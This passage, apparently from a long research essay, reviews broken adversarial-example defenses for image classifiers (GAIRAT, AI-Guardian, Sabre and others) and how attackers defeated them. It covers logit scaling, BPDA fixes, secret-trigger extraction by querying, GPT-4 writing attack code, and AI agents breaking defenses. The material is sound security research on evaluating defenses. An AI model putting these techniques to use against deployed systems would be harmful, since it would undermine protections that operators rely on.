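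SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at nearby points, reduced logit squeezing's accuracy to 54.1 percent, while better-tuned PGD with one start reduced it to 39.0 percent. The reviewers of feature scattering had asked for an attack that works without gradients. For logit squeezing too, such an attack would have revealed only part of the problem.

Mosbach's team mistakenly reported that the MNIST model trained only on clean images with logit pairing improved on adversarial training by 1.7 points. Their table lists 88.9 percent for that model and 88.2 and 88.0 percent for the two adversarially trained models. The 1.7-point improvement belongs to the model that combined logit pairing with half adversarial training. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so chance alone could produce differences of this size. The four-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is better evidence that logit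 pairing can help.

### Whether the authors withdrew logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* has not been withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. Its record lists a single version, dated March 16, 2018, and the comment field contains only "10 pages", with no conference and no withdrawal notice. The abstract still includes the claim of state-of-the-art results on ImageNet. The server marks withdrawals, as it did when Qian Ma withdrew the 2023 preprint defending AmI.

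The preprint's record doesn't show whether the paper was withdrawn from a conference, because authors can withdraw a submission and leave the preprint up. At a conference that keeps unsuccessful submissions private, readers would see neither the withdrawal nor the reason for it. The public correction of logit pairing therefore consists of two critical papers and one sentence about private correspondence, none of which appears in the preprint.

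### How GAIRAT weights its training images

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, started from the observation that even large networks struggle to fit all the adversarial images they see in training. They proposed to spend the network's limited capacity on images close to the boundary between two classes, which are the easiest to attack. (Jingfeng Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang of feature scattering.)

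To estimate how close an image is, GAIRAT counts the PGD steps needed to change its label. If that number is κ, out of a maximum of $K$ steps, the image's loss gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\left(\lambda+5\left(1-2\kappa/K\right)\right)}{2}.$$

In the main experiments λ was 0 and $K$ was 10, which gives these weights:

| Steps needed (κ) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
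| Weight | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

A κ of 0 means that the network mislabels the unaltered image, and a κ of 10 means that PGD failed to cause an error in ten steps. GAIRAT then divides each weight by the total for the batch. If PGD needs two steps to cause an error on one image in a batch of ten, needs five on another and fails on the other eight, the first image gets 67 percent of the total weight, the second gets 33 percent, and the other eight together get about 0.02 percent.

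GAIRAT began weighting images after 60 of 120 passes over the data, because κ means little while the network is still poor. From then on, it nearly ignored images on which the network already resisted PGD. This makes sense if those images are also safe from other attacks, but otherwise the network gets little training on images that another attack can still exploit.

### PGD results and stronger attacks

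The main results cover two PGD tests on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 0.031. The first used 20 steps from one random start, and the second used 40 steps from each of five random starts. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| Training method | PGD, one start | PGD, five starts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.0% | 51.3% | 0.7 points |
| GAIRAT | 57.8% | 55.6% | 2.2 points |
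| TRADES | 56.4% | 54.3% | 2.1 points |
| TRADES with GAIRAT's weights | 63.3% | 56.8% | 6.6 points |

GAIRAT's weighting appeared to add about 4 points to adversarial training even under the longer test. It also made each method lose about three times as much when the attack improved. But friendly adversarial training lost 5.1 points without the weighting, so the larger losses are weaker evidence of a fault than they seem. Zhang and colleagues also saved each network repeatedly during training and kept the version that did best against the 20-step attack on the test images, which probably inflated every method's results for that attack.

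The most damaging result is in an appendix, where Zhang and colleagues mentioned that under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the accuracy of both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training fell to around 40 percent on a smaller network. GAIRAT's advantage had apparently disappeared. They attributed this to a mismatch between training with PGD and testing with a different attack, and left the problem for future work.

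In the conclusion they went further and conceded that GAIRAT defends well against PGD but "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". They argued that nobody can expect a defense trained with one attack to stop all the others. This is a candid description of their method, but it doesn't support the claim of greater robustness, because a white-box threat model lets the attacker use any attack that keeps the pixel changes within a set limit. Mądry's team also trained with PGD alone, and their model held up almost equally well against the other gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack.

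The reviewers probably did not see this concession. It cites a preprint from February 2021, so the authors wrote or at least revised that sentence after ICLR announced its decisions in January.

Zhang and colleagues did run AutoAttack, but reported the result only for a variant trained with 500,000 extra images. The variant kept 59.64 percent accuracy, compared with 59.53 percent for the method they had built on, a difference of 11 images in a test set of 10,000. They also tested the variant with a slightly smaller perturbation bound, 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314), which may explain the whole difference.

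The variant also differs from GAIRAT in a way that matters more. For each image, it combined a loss on the PGD example with a loss on a Carlini–Wagner example:

$$w\,\ell_{\text{PGD}}+(1-w)\,\ell_{\text{CW}}.$$

The two weights always add up to 1, so an image that resisted PGD kept its full influence on this part of the training, but through a different attack. GAIRAT would have given it almost no weight. The AutoAttack result therefore comes from a method without GAIRAT's main weakness.

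On their code page, Zhang and colleagues describe the variant as the best publicly available model of its size for both ordinary accuracy and robustness. Their table lists one released model with higher robustness (60.04 percent) and another with higher ordinary accuracy. It also includes feature scattering's AutoAttack result, so they had seen how far accuracy measured with PGD could drop under AutoAttack. They invite other researchers to attack their models and provide the variant for download.

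### The logit-scaling attack

In March 2021, two months before the conference, Hitaj and colleagues reduced GAIRAT's accuracy from 55 to 44 percent on a network trained only on CIFAR-10 (*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, 2021). They used ordinary PGD but multiplied the logits by a constant before computing the loss.

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number can't change the network's answer, since the highest score stays highest. But it does change the direction of the attack. If $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$ and $c$ is the constant, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

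$$\nabla_x L=c\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\left(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\right),\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{c z_k}}{\sum_j e^{c z_j}}.$$

Each term pushes the image away from the true label $y$ and toward one wrong label, in proportion to that label's probability. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the $c$ in front has no effect, and $c$ changes the attack only through the probabilities.

Suppose the true label has a logit of 1.0, the closest wrong label has 0.8 and the other eight have 0. With $c=1$, the closest wrong label gets only 22 percent of the total weight on wrong labels. The rest pulls the image toward eight labels that the model is unlikely to predict. With $c=10$, the closest wrong label gets 99.7 percent. The attack then behaves much like one with a margin loss, which compares the true label's logit only with the highest logit among the wrong labels.

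This may be why GAIRAT did well against plain PGD. Training put almost no weight on images that already resisted PGD, so it did little to separate their logits further. Hitaj and colleagues also attributed the weakness to the reweighting, which they thought biased the model toward certain samples. Their result is close to the 40 percent that the GAIRAT paper had reported in its appendix for an attack with a margin loss.

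Mądry's model kept 44.04 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, so GAIRAT no longer appeared to be ahead. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks, but AutoAttack is normally the harder one.

The attackers overstated one point in their abstract, where they mentioned the 59 percent result under AutoAttack and wrote that their analysis "shows the opposite". That figure is for the variant with extra data, so a lower score for GAIRAT itself doesn't contradict it.

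In their attack paper, Hitaj and colleagues cite GAIRAT's OpenReview thread for an argument that the defenders based on PGD with 200 steps. Running more steps had exposed the weakness of logit pairing, but it could not settle whether GAIRAT was robust. Zhang and colleagues had already found that accuracy leveled off as they increased PGD from 10 to 100 steps. However, an attack that follows the wrong direction can converge and still miss the adversarial example.

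ICLR kept GAIRAT in its program, and Zhang and colleagues presented it as a talk. The final paper includes the concession about other attacks, but its abstract still contains the claim that the method "boosts the robustness of standard adversarial training".

### What a comment can change before a decision

AutoAttack, which needs no tuning, had been public for seven months when GAIRAT appeared in October 2020. An outsider could have asked for the main method's AutoAttack result in one sentence, without running any attack. Authors have a strong reason to answer such a question before the decision, because the reviewers and area chair can count silence against them. Ignoring it after acceptance has few consequences.

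An early comment can also give reviewers independent evidence. The NeurIPS reviewers of feature scattering suspected gradient masking but had only the paper's own numbers. If a commenter posts adversarial images, the area chair or anyone else can check them just by confirming that each image stays within the bound and that the model misclassifies it. This takes far less skill than designing the attack.

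A critic can test the original defense only if the authors have released the model. ICLR doesn't require them to, and a critic who has to rebuild a defense may get it wrong. Carlini and his colleagues made an error when they rebuilt stochastic activation pruning, and it went uncorrected for more than two years. If they had posted their attack as a comment a week before the decision, ICLR could have rejected the paper on faulty evidence. The defense did turn out to be broken, but a sound defense could be rejected the same way if its authors had only a few days to find the critic's mistake. Comments deserve more weight when they come with code or images, and when the authors have had time to reply.

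A comment posted after the decision no longer affects whether the conference accepts the paper, but it can warn readers who visit the OpenReview page and may lead the authors to revise their preprint. Critics also have less reason to comment by then, since they can publish their critique as a paper instead.

At ICLR 2020, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* proposed keeping only the $k$ largest values in each layer of a network and setting the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, which makes the network's output jump. These jumps hinder an attacker who computes the gradient at one point, but much less one who averages the slope over many nearby points. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng wrote in their abstract that the method "purposely invalidates" the gradient. Two years earlier, Athalye's team had described defenses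 of this kind as giving a false sense of security, so a commenter could have objected after reading only the abstract.

ICLR had already accepted this paper when Tramèr and colleagues broke its defense in their February 2020 paper on thirteen defenses. Their attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 0 percent, whereas AutoAttack left it at 19 percent. They had contacted the authors privately, but only after the acceptance decision, which was too late to help the reviewers. The conference's page for the paper still has the original abstract.

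### Why successful comments are hard to count

The best-known failures are a biased sample, because people mostly study defenses that a conference accepted. Carlini observed in 2020 that many flawed defenses appear as preprints and never get into a conference, and he was more concerned about the ones that do. If a comment keeps a paper from being published, researchers have little reason to write an attack paper about it later.

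Studying only accepted papers can give a misleading picture of public comments, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a conference receives 100 flawed defenses. Commenters break 20 of them before the decision, and 16 of those are rejected or withdrawn. Reviewers catch 50 of the other 80, so the conference accepts 34 flawed papers. Someone who studied only those 34 would see the four papers accepted despite a correct comment, but not the 16 rejected or withdrawn after one.

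ICLR's archive could correct some of this bias, since it keeps rejected papers and late withdrawals. A researcher could compare the date of each critical comment with the date of the withdrawal. The reason for the withdrawal would often remain unclear, because authors may withdraw after low scores, a private email or a better chance to publish elsewhere. The archive also lacks papers that authors abandoned before submission because a colleague had broken the defense.

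## Two IEEE Security and Privacy papers with impossible claims: AI-Guardian and Sabre

ICLR's archive lets outsiders look for flawed papers that reviewers rejected. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer-security conference, has no such archive. It accepted a defense called AI-Guardian in 2023 and another called Sabre in 2024. Carlini broke both, and both papers reported results that no defense could have achieved.

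### The gray-image limit

A reader can check one of Sabre's results without running any code. The blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) reproduces a graph of accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which Sabre still labels over 60 percent of images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5.

MNIST pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an attacker who can change every value by up to 0.5 can turn every digit into the same gray square. Verma and Swami had explained this in their 2019 paper on output codes, although a graph next to the explanation contradicted it. A classifier that always gives the square the same label is right only for the images that had that label. Carlini put the limit on accuracy at 10 percent because there are ten digits. The exact limit is 11.35 percent, because the digits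 are not equally common and the most frequent one, 1, accounts for 1,135 of the 10,000 test images.

The limit applies to any classifier that must output a digit, regardless of its design or training. An accuracy of 60 percent at a bound of 0.5 therefore means that the evaluation missed an attack that needs no gradient and no knowledge of the model. This also casts doubt on the rest of the graph, because an attack that fails at 0.5 for technical reasons may well fail at the usual MNIST bound of 0.3 for the same reasons. At 0.3, there is no such simple limit to expose the mistake.

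The argument was not new in 2024. Carlini noted that he and his co-authors had already made it in two papers.

### Other impossible results

Sabre also appeared to do better under attack. One row of a table in the paper gives 83 percent accuracy on ordinary images and 94 percent on attacked ones. The authors told Carlini this was because the defense removes noise from its inputs, which improves accuracy.

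Carlini replied that if this were so, an attack that returned the image unchanged would be stronger than the attacks in the paper. An unchanged image is always within the bound, so robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy. His reply assumes that both figures come from the same defense with the same settings. If the authors had switched part of it off for the ordinary images, 83 percent would not be the correct upper limit on robust accuracy, but the row would then compare two different systems.

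AI-Guardian's graphs go further past what is possible. In the 2024 post, Carlini described a plot in which attacks succeed only about 30 percent of the time when each pixel may change by 2.5, on a scale that ends at 1. In his earlier attack paper on the defense, Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, he had given the change as 2.0. The difference doesn't matter, because an attacker who can change pixels by 1 can already replace any image with any other:

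| Bound on MNIST | What the attacker can do | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Raise black to 0.3 or lower white to 0.7 | No simple limit |
| 0.5 | Turn every image into the same gray square | 11.35% |
| 1.0 | Replace any image with any other | 0%, unless the model gives every image the same label |
| 2.0 or 2.5 | Nothing more than at 1.0 | The same as at 1.0 |

The plots also showed attacks succeeding less often at larger bounds. One attack on MNIST succeeded 20 percent of the time at a bound of 0.75 but less than 10 percent at 1.0. The success rate should not fall, because an attacker with the larger allowance could still use the smaller change.

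The AI-Guardian paper also claims that an attacker who can overwrite the central 90 percent of an image succeeds less than 15 percent of the time. Carlini called this exceptionally unlikely but "not mathematically *impossible*" in 2023, and impossible in 2024. The 2023 wording is more precise, since a model could in theory ignore the center of every image. But nearly all MNIST digits lie entirely within that area and have a blank border, so pasting the center of a 3 over a 7 produces an ordinary picture of a 3. A model that works on unaltered digits will label that picture a 3, so the claim can't be true of such a model.

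### How AI-Guardian works

AI-Guardian deliberately uses a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) noticed that when they added a trigger to an adversarial image, the network usually responded to the trigger rather than the adversarial change. They proposed planting a backdoor in their own model and having the server add the trigger to every image it receives.

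AI-Guardian's backdoor shuffles the labels of triggered images, so that each label becomes a different one. If the shuffle $P$ turns 7 into 2, the network learns to classify a plain 7 as "7" and a 7 with the trigger as "2". The server then reverses the shuffle and reports "7". An ordinary backdoor would make the classifier useless, because it sends every triggered image to the same label.

The trigger consists of a mask $M$, which is 1 where the original pixel stays and 0 where the defense covers it, and a pattern $Z$ that fills the covered pixels. With $f$ as the network, the defended answer is

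$$g(x)=P^{-1}\left[f(t(x))\right],\qquad t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z.$$

The designers also trained the network on adversarial examples made with an earlier version of the model.

AI-Guardian's main claim was that it cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3 to 3.2 percent, while lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.9 points and increasing running time by 0.36 percent. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy far more.

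The defense depends on the attacker not knowing the mask, the pattern or the shuffle. In the threat model, the attacker has the network $f$ and can send images to the defended system, but the trigger stays on the server. The designers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get it. A defense may keep a small secret like this, provided nobody can work it out from the system's outputs.

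### Recovering the trigger

Carlini worked out all three parts of the secret, one after another, in experiments on MNIST.

1. **The mask.** Covered pixels cannot affect the defended system's answer. Carlini sent it an all-black image, then a series of images that were black except for one white pixel. Wherever the scores stayed exactly the same, the mask covered that pixel. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.
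2. **The shuffle.** Training taught the network to turn a 7 into a 2 when a small part of the image changed, which made it unusually easy to push 7s toward "2". For each pair of digits, Carlini ran PGD for only ten steps to look for one change that would turn many images of the first digit into the second. The easiest target for each digit revealed the shuffle. There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten labels, but he needed to test only 90 pairs, and he used the undefended network without querying the server.
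3. **The pattern.** He then searched for the pattern $Z'$ that made his own copy of the defense give the same scores as the real one:

$$\min_{Z'}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left\|g(x)-P^{-1}\left[f(M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z')\right]\right\|.$$

The last step could reuse the answers from the first. Each answer contains ten scores, so 785 of them give 7,850 numbers from which to find at most 784 unknown pixel values. (Carlini's paper has the inequality for the required number of images the wrong way round. It makes no difference here, because he had about ten times as many as he needed.)

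He trained 100 models for each step, with random secrets, and recovered the secret every time. Once he knew it, he could run a standard attack on the whole defense. On the official AI-Guardian models, at a bound of 0.25, he made the system give a wrong label of his choice for 92 percent of images and reduced its accuracy to 0 percent.

In his introduction, Carlini summarized this as cutting robustness from a claimed 98 percent to 8 percent. The 8 percent appears to be the share of images that did not get the attacker's chosen label. It isn't accuracy, since the model misclassified those images too.

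The attack relied on the exact scores for every label. A server that returned only the top label would prevent the mask test as Carlini described it, because most single-pixel changes don't change which label is on top. He said he had also developed an attack that needed no queries and worked well, though not as well as the published one. Hiding the scores might therefore have made an attack harder without preventing it.

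The attack would also take more work with larger images or more labels. With one query per pixel, an image 224 pixels wide and high would require 50,177 queries, and the number of label pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of labels. Carlini argued that refuting one of the paper's claims was enough to show the scheme was insecure. That is the normal standard for white-box claims, but he didn't measure how much protection AI-Guardian gives on larger images.

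One of his criticisms was too sweeping, or at least easy to misread. He wrote that the designers had not tried to extract the secret by querying the model. They had, however, tried to recover the trigger in other ways. A symposium poster by Zhu and colleagues shows the failed reconstructions from two existing backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, and mentions that attacks designed to reconstruct a model's inputs also failed. But those tools were built for ordinary backdoors, and none was designed to compare the defended and undefended outputs. As with the adversarial attacks on earlier defenses, testing existing tools revealed little about an attack aimed at the designers' own system.

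### GPT-4's part in the two attacks

Carlini wrote the AI-Guardian attack with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to find out whether it could help with this kind of research. He supplied the ideas and GPT-4 wrote the code. The transcript, dated June 7, 2023, includes several false starts, which he blamed on his own bad ideas. For instance, he first tried to recover the pattern without the shuffle, and GPT-4 wrote working code for an attack that couldn't succeed.

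Carlini wrote in the abstract that he had written none of the attack code, but later in the paper he mentioned fixing simple bugs by hand when that was quicker. He was also sure that he could have written the whole attack faster himself. GPT-4 was good at routine code and made its mistakes in the more complicated parts. It didn't ask for help when an instruction was unclear, and it repeated errors he had already corrected.

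For the paper attacking Sabre, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini had GPT-4 examine Sabre's figures, and it spotted flaws in them. It read Sabre's accuracy at a bound of 0.5 as 92.66 percent, but his blog post gives "over 60%". GPT-4 may have misread the graph, or the two numbers may refer to different results. Both are far above the limit, so the conclusion holds either way.

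This suggests that spotting the problem did not require years of experience with attacks. It doesn't show that GPT-4 would have made a good reviewer, since a model that finds fault with every figure would also have found fault with these. Testing that would require giving it sound papers as well and counting the false alarms.

By 2025, AI agents could break some defenses without a person supplying the ideas. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that their strongest combination of agents broke 87 percent of defenses written like homework exercises but only 37 percent of real research defenses. Claude Opus 4 broke only slightly more of the exercises than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 (79 versus 75 percent), but more than twice as many of the real defenses (30 versus 13 percent). Much stronger models have since replaced both.

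### The response from AI-Guardian's authors

The AI-Guardian team acknowledged that the attack worked. They had given Carlini their source code, discussed the defense with him and commented on drafts of his paper. He thought their help improved the paper significantly. He began with his own version of the defense, built from the description in the AI-Guardian paper, and switched to the official models once he had the code. Switching avoided the kind of error that had spoiled the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning.

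Their public material is less clear. The symposium poster still has the 3.2 percent figure and the statement that existing methods cannot recover the trigger. It also lists as limitations that the trigger must be kept secure and that the defense has no theoretical guarantee. A reader would not learn from the poster that someone had extracted the trigger, but it is from 2023 and may be older than the attack.

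Carlini chose to study AI-Guardian because IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure". The case therefore can't show how often S&P accepts bad defenses.

### Sabre's first release: a BPDA wrapper too many

The next year's S&P paper, *Sabre* by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras (2024), proposed cleaning each input in two stages before classification. First, a spectral filter treats an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and weakens some of them. A neural network then rebuilds the input from what remains. Diallo and Patras presented Sabre as a defense against white-box attackers.

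The attack code released with Sabre put a BPDA wrapper around the cleaning step, so the attack used an approximation of that step's gradient. When Carlini removed the wrapper, the attack reduced accuracy to 0 percent. The cleaning step evidently had a usable gradient that the wrapper had been discarding.

A toy filter shows how much harm this can do. Suppose it replaces two neighboring pixels, $a$ and $b$, with their average, and the classifier's loss is three times the first cleaned pixel minus twice the second. Both cleaned pixels equal the average, so the loss is

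$$3\cdot\frac{a+b}{2}-2\cdot\frac{a+b}{2}=\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

An attacker should raise both pixels. If the stand-in treats the filter as doing nothing, the gradient becomes 3 for $a$ and −2 for $b$. PGD then raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount, so the average and the loss never change.

This stand-in works for rounding, but a filter mixes many pixels together, so the same stand-in can point the attack in a useless direction. One of the NeurIPS 2019 reviewers had made a related objection to using BPDA on the detector with two opposing tests. A reviewer who checked only whether Sabre's evaluation included an adaptive attack would have found BPDA there and might have been reassured.

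### The second release: rounding

Diallo and Patras replied that the first release of their code had been incomplete, and sent out a new version. It rounded the pixel values, which the original paper had not described. The new code chose the number of decimal places, $d$, from the attacker's bound:

$$d=\max\left(\min\left(-\lfloor\log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon)\rfloor-1,\ 1\right),\ 0\right).$$

For the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, $d$ is 1, so the defense rounds each value to the nearest tenth. For the MNIST bound of 0.3, $d$ is 0, so each value becomes 0 or 1.

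The rounding function in the code is called `diff_round`, which suggests a smoothed version of rounding that has a gradient. But a smooth curve that closely imitates rounding is still almost flat between its jumps, so its gradient can be almost as useless to PGD as that of exact rounding. This time the attack lacked the stand-in gradient it needed, so Carlini added a BPDA wrapper around the rounding, again by changing one line.

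According to the abstract of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, this reduced robust accuracy below baseline levels. On MNIST, however, the attack succeeded only 21 percent of the time. Carlini's blog post describes the second version as broken without giving this figure.

The rounding rule probably explains the weak result. At a bound of 0.3, an attacker can push a pixel across the halfway point only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, so rounding removes most of the attacker's changes. This protection is real, but it comes from the simplicity of MNIST's images and would also help an ordinary classifier, so it is little evidence that Sabre's filter works.

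Color photographs have pixel values all along the scale. A value of 0.52 rounds to 0.5 at the nearest tenth, but an attacker who can add 0.031 before rounding makes it 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. Rounding therefore turns a change of 0.031 into one of 0.1. If values were spread evenly, the attacker could change the rounded value of about 62 percent of them and would have no effect on the rest.

The rule also depends on a setting for the attacker's bound, and skips the rounding when that setting is zero. If an evaluator changed the setting along with the strength of the attack, a graph of accuracy against the bound would show one defense up to some bound and a different one beyond it. A test on unaltered images with the setting at zero would leave out the rounding. The figures for ordinary and attacked images could have come from different systems in this way, though nothing in the code shows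 that this happened in the original paper.

### Six emails and an appeal to the program chairs

Carlini sent the second attack to Diallo and Patras about six weeks before he published anything, so around late March 2024. They replied that the earlier fix was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Their reply is at least consistent with the arithmetic above, since the rounding protects digits much better than photographs.

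Carlini asked for the adjustment. By his account, he sent six emails over the six weeks and received no code, no description of the adjustment and no pointer to where the paper explained it. He then asked the program chairs, who run the conference's reviewing, to help him get the information. He wrote that after several exchanges "this did not lead to any progress".

He doesn't give the chairs' reasons, and he doesn't report that they set the authors a deadline, asked the original reviewers to look again or considered removing the paper. Neither the chairs nor the authors have given a public account, so we can't tell how hard the chairs tried. They were in an awkward position because the conference had accepted the paper, an outsider had broken two versions of the code, and the authors were saying that a third version would answer him. The chairs could reasonably have waited a week or two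 for that version. But by early May the conference was two weeks away, and they were about to let the authors present results that contradicted the gray-image limit, a contradiction the chairs could have checked without any new code.

On May 6, Carlini published the blog post and the first version of the attack paper. Several people he respected had tried to talk him out of it. He felt bad about criticizing volunteer reviewers, but he argued that they had been either unable to do the job or too overworked to do it properly.

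### The third and fourth releases

The paper stayed in the conference program, and Diallo presented it. On about May 27, the authors sent Carlini a third version. Carlini estimated that about 300 lines had changed and complained that the paper didn't describe these changes either. He commented out one line while running the attack, and accuracy fell to 0 percent again.

Carlini left that line out only while searching for adversarial images. The images he found still fooled the full defense, so the line had only been masking the gradient. Fooling only the version without the line would not have shown that the full defense was broken.

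He broke a fourth release by reversing the sign of the attack's step size, and the final version of his paper, dated July 1, 2024, covers it. With the wrong sign, PGD reduces the model's error and makes the image easier to classify. Reversing the sign could help only if the original code had been running the attack in the wrong direction, because either the step or the gradient was reversed.

An evaluator can catch this kind of mistake by running the attack for one small step and checking whether the loss has gone up. If the loss goes down on most images, the attack is moving them in the wrong direction. The evaluator needs the code to run this test but doesn't need to understand the defense.

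None of the four attacks required a new idea. Carlini found them uninteresting and described the third as having "nothing new to learn from". But he had to read the code closely for each attack, and start over with every release.

### The authors' explanations

Some of what Diallo and Patras told Carlini is plausible. Researchers often tidy up their code before releasing it and break something in the process, and Carlini accepted that a first release can contain bugs. Conference papers also have limited space, so authors have to leave out some details.

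Their statements about the rounding are harder to reconcile. They told him that the first release failed because it was incomplete, which implies that the missing parts were necessary for security, but also that the paper could leave those parts out because they were not fundamental to the method. Readers needed to know about the rounding if the defense depended on it, and otherwise the first break stands against the defense as published.

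The authors might have meant that rounding was a minor part of the idea, even though the measured results depended on it. Authors do draw this distinction, and it isn't absurd. But the paper still omits a detail that readers need to reproduce its results, since the version without rounding had an accuracy of 0 percent.

It is also unclear from the published evidence when Diallo and Patras added the rounding to the defense. They may have used it in the original experiments and left it out of both the paper and the first release, or they may have added it after the first attack. Carlini treated it as new. The long wait for the CIFAR-10 adjustment slightly supports his view, because the paper already claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 and Diallo and Patras should have had the code that produced those results. But they may have struggled to reassemble old experiments, which happens fairly often in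 honest research.

In either case, nobody outside the team could have evaluated Sabre from the paper alone. For AI-Guardian, Carlini built his own version from the paper's description and then confirmed that his attack worked on the official one. If he had done the same with Sabre, the authors could have replied that he had left out the rounding, which he could not have known about from the paper.

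### What the conference's record shows

Sabre appears on pages 2901 to 2919 of the proceedings. Its entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, has no correction or link to the attack. This is only weak evidence that the publisher never issued a correction, because a bibliography might not list an erratum. Diallo and Patras also appear to have made no public statement after the fourth break. Carlini's attack paper prints their response to him, which makes it the best source for their side.

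The original claims have since reached new readers. An AI-written review on a web page about the Sabre talk calls Sabre "a genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense" and doesn't mention that anyone broke it.

S&P keeps its reviews private, so we can't tell whether a reviewer objected to the impossible figures and was overruled, or whether nobody noticed them. The two cases do weaken one explanation for bad defense papers, Carlini's 2020 suggestion that people trained in machine learning find security evaluation difficult. S&P is run by security researchers, yet it accepted such papers in two consecutive years, even though their graphs were enough to raise suspicion. Sabre had even compared its method with ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's team had broken in 2020.

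A shortage of experts in adversarial examples could still explain why the claims passed review, since security is a broad field and few of its researchers work on image classifiers. But the gray-image argument takes only simple arithmetic, and Carlini and his co-authors had included it in their 2019 guidelines. A reviewer who knew nothing about gradients could have used it, if they had known to look for it or had asked what a change of 2.5 could mean on a scale with a range of 1.

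Carlini thought that by 2024 hundreds or even thousands of people could break defenses like these, and he was surprised that so few tried. He made a standing offer to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next adversarial-example defense at one of the four top security conferences and sent him the attack before he posted his own.

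## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: an attack paper that had to be corrected

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense posted by two Google DeepMind researchers in August 2024, seemed to match the best adversarially trained models without any adversarial training. Carlini and three colleagues reported in November that they had broken it, but their code mistakenly changed the images by much more than the stated bound.

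Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the defense in a preprint, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, and also presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, listed no other version as of July 2026. No main conference had accepted the defense, so the case is mainly useful for showing how an attack is corrected.

### Several resolutions, several layers and CrossMax

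Fort and Lakshminarayanan based the defense on human vision. Eyes make small involuntary movements and see much of a scene blurred, so a person recognizes an object from many slightly different views. The defense imitates this by copying a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and color. The network receives all four copies at once, enlarged to the same size.

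The defense also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer and found that attacks on the final layer mostly did not fool the classifiers on earlier layers. If an attack made the network label a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still labeled it a dog. The defense therefore combines the predictions from many layers, in the hope that an attacker would have to fool most of them at once.

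Averaging the predictions would let one layer with an extreme score outweigh the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead proposed a rule called CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. If $z_{n,c}$ is the score that predictor $n$ gives class $c$, the rule is

$$u_{n,c}=z_{n,c}-\max_j z_{n,j},\qquad v_{n,c}=u_{n,c}-\max_m u_{m,c},\qquad y_c=\operatorname{median}_n\, v_{n,c}.$$

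Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines the scores of several predictors. It first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across predictors from all the scores for that class and takes the median. When the predictors are layers of one network, it takes the third-highest score instead of the median.

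Suppose an attacker has pushed one of three predictors strongly toward "car":

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Predictor B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Predictor C, attacked | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Average | 4 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The average gives "car", but CrossMax still gives "cat".

The same arithmetic makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. The CrossMax score for "car" depends only on predictor B, so its gradient gives no information about how to change A. The score for "dog" is A's gap between dog and cat minus B's gap, or (3 − 5) − (3 − 4) = −1. An attacker who follows that score's gradient will push B away from "dog", but the attack needs most predictors to answer "dog".

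### The claims and the evidence for them

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed about 72 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at the usual bound of 8/255. Adding light adversarial training raised these figures to 78 and 51 percent. The best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scored 73.71 and 42.67 percent. In a blog post that August, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, Fort said they had matched or beaten the state of the art with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

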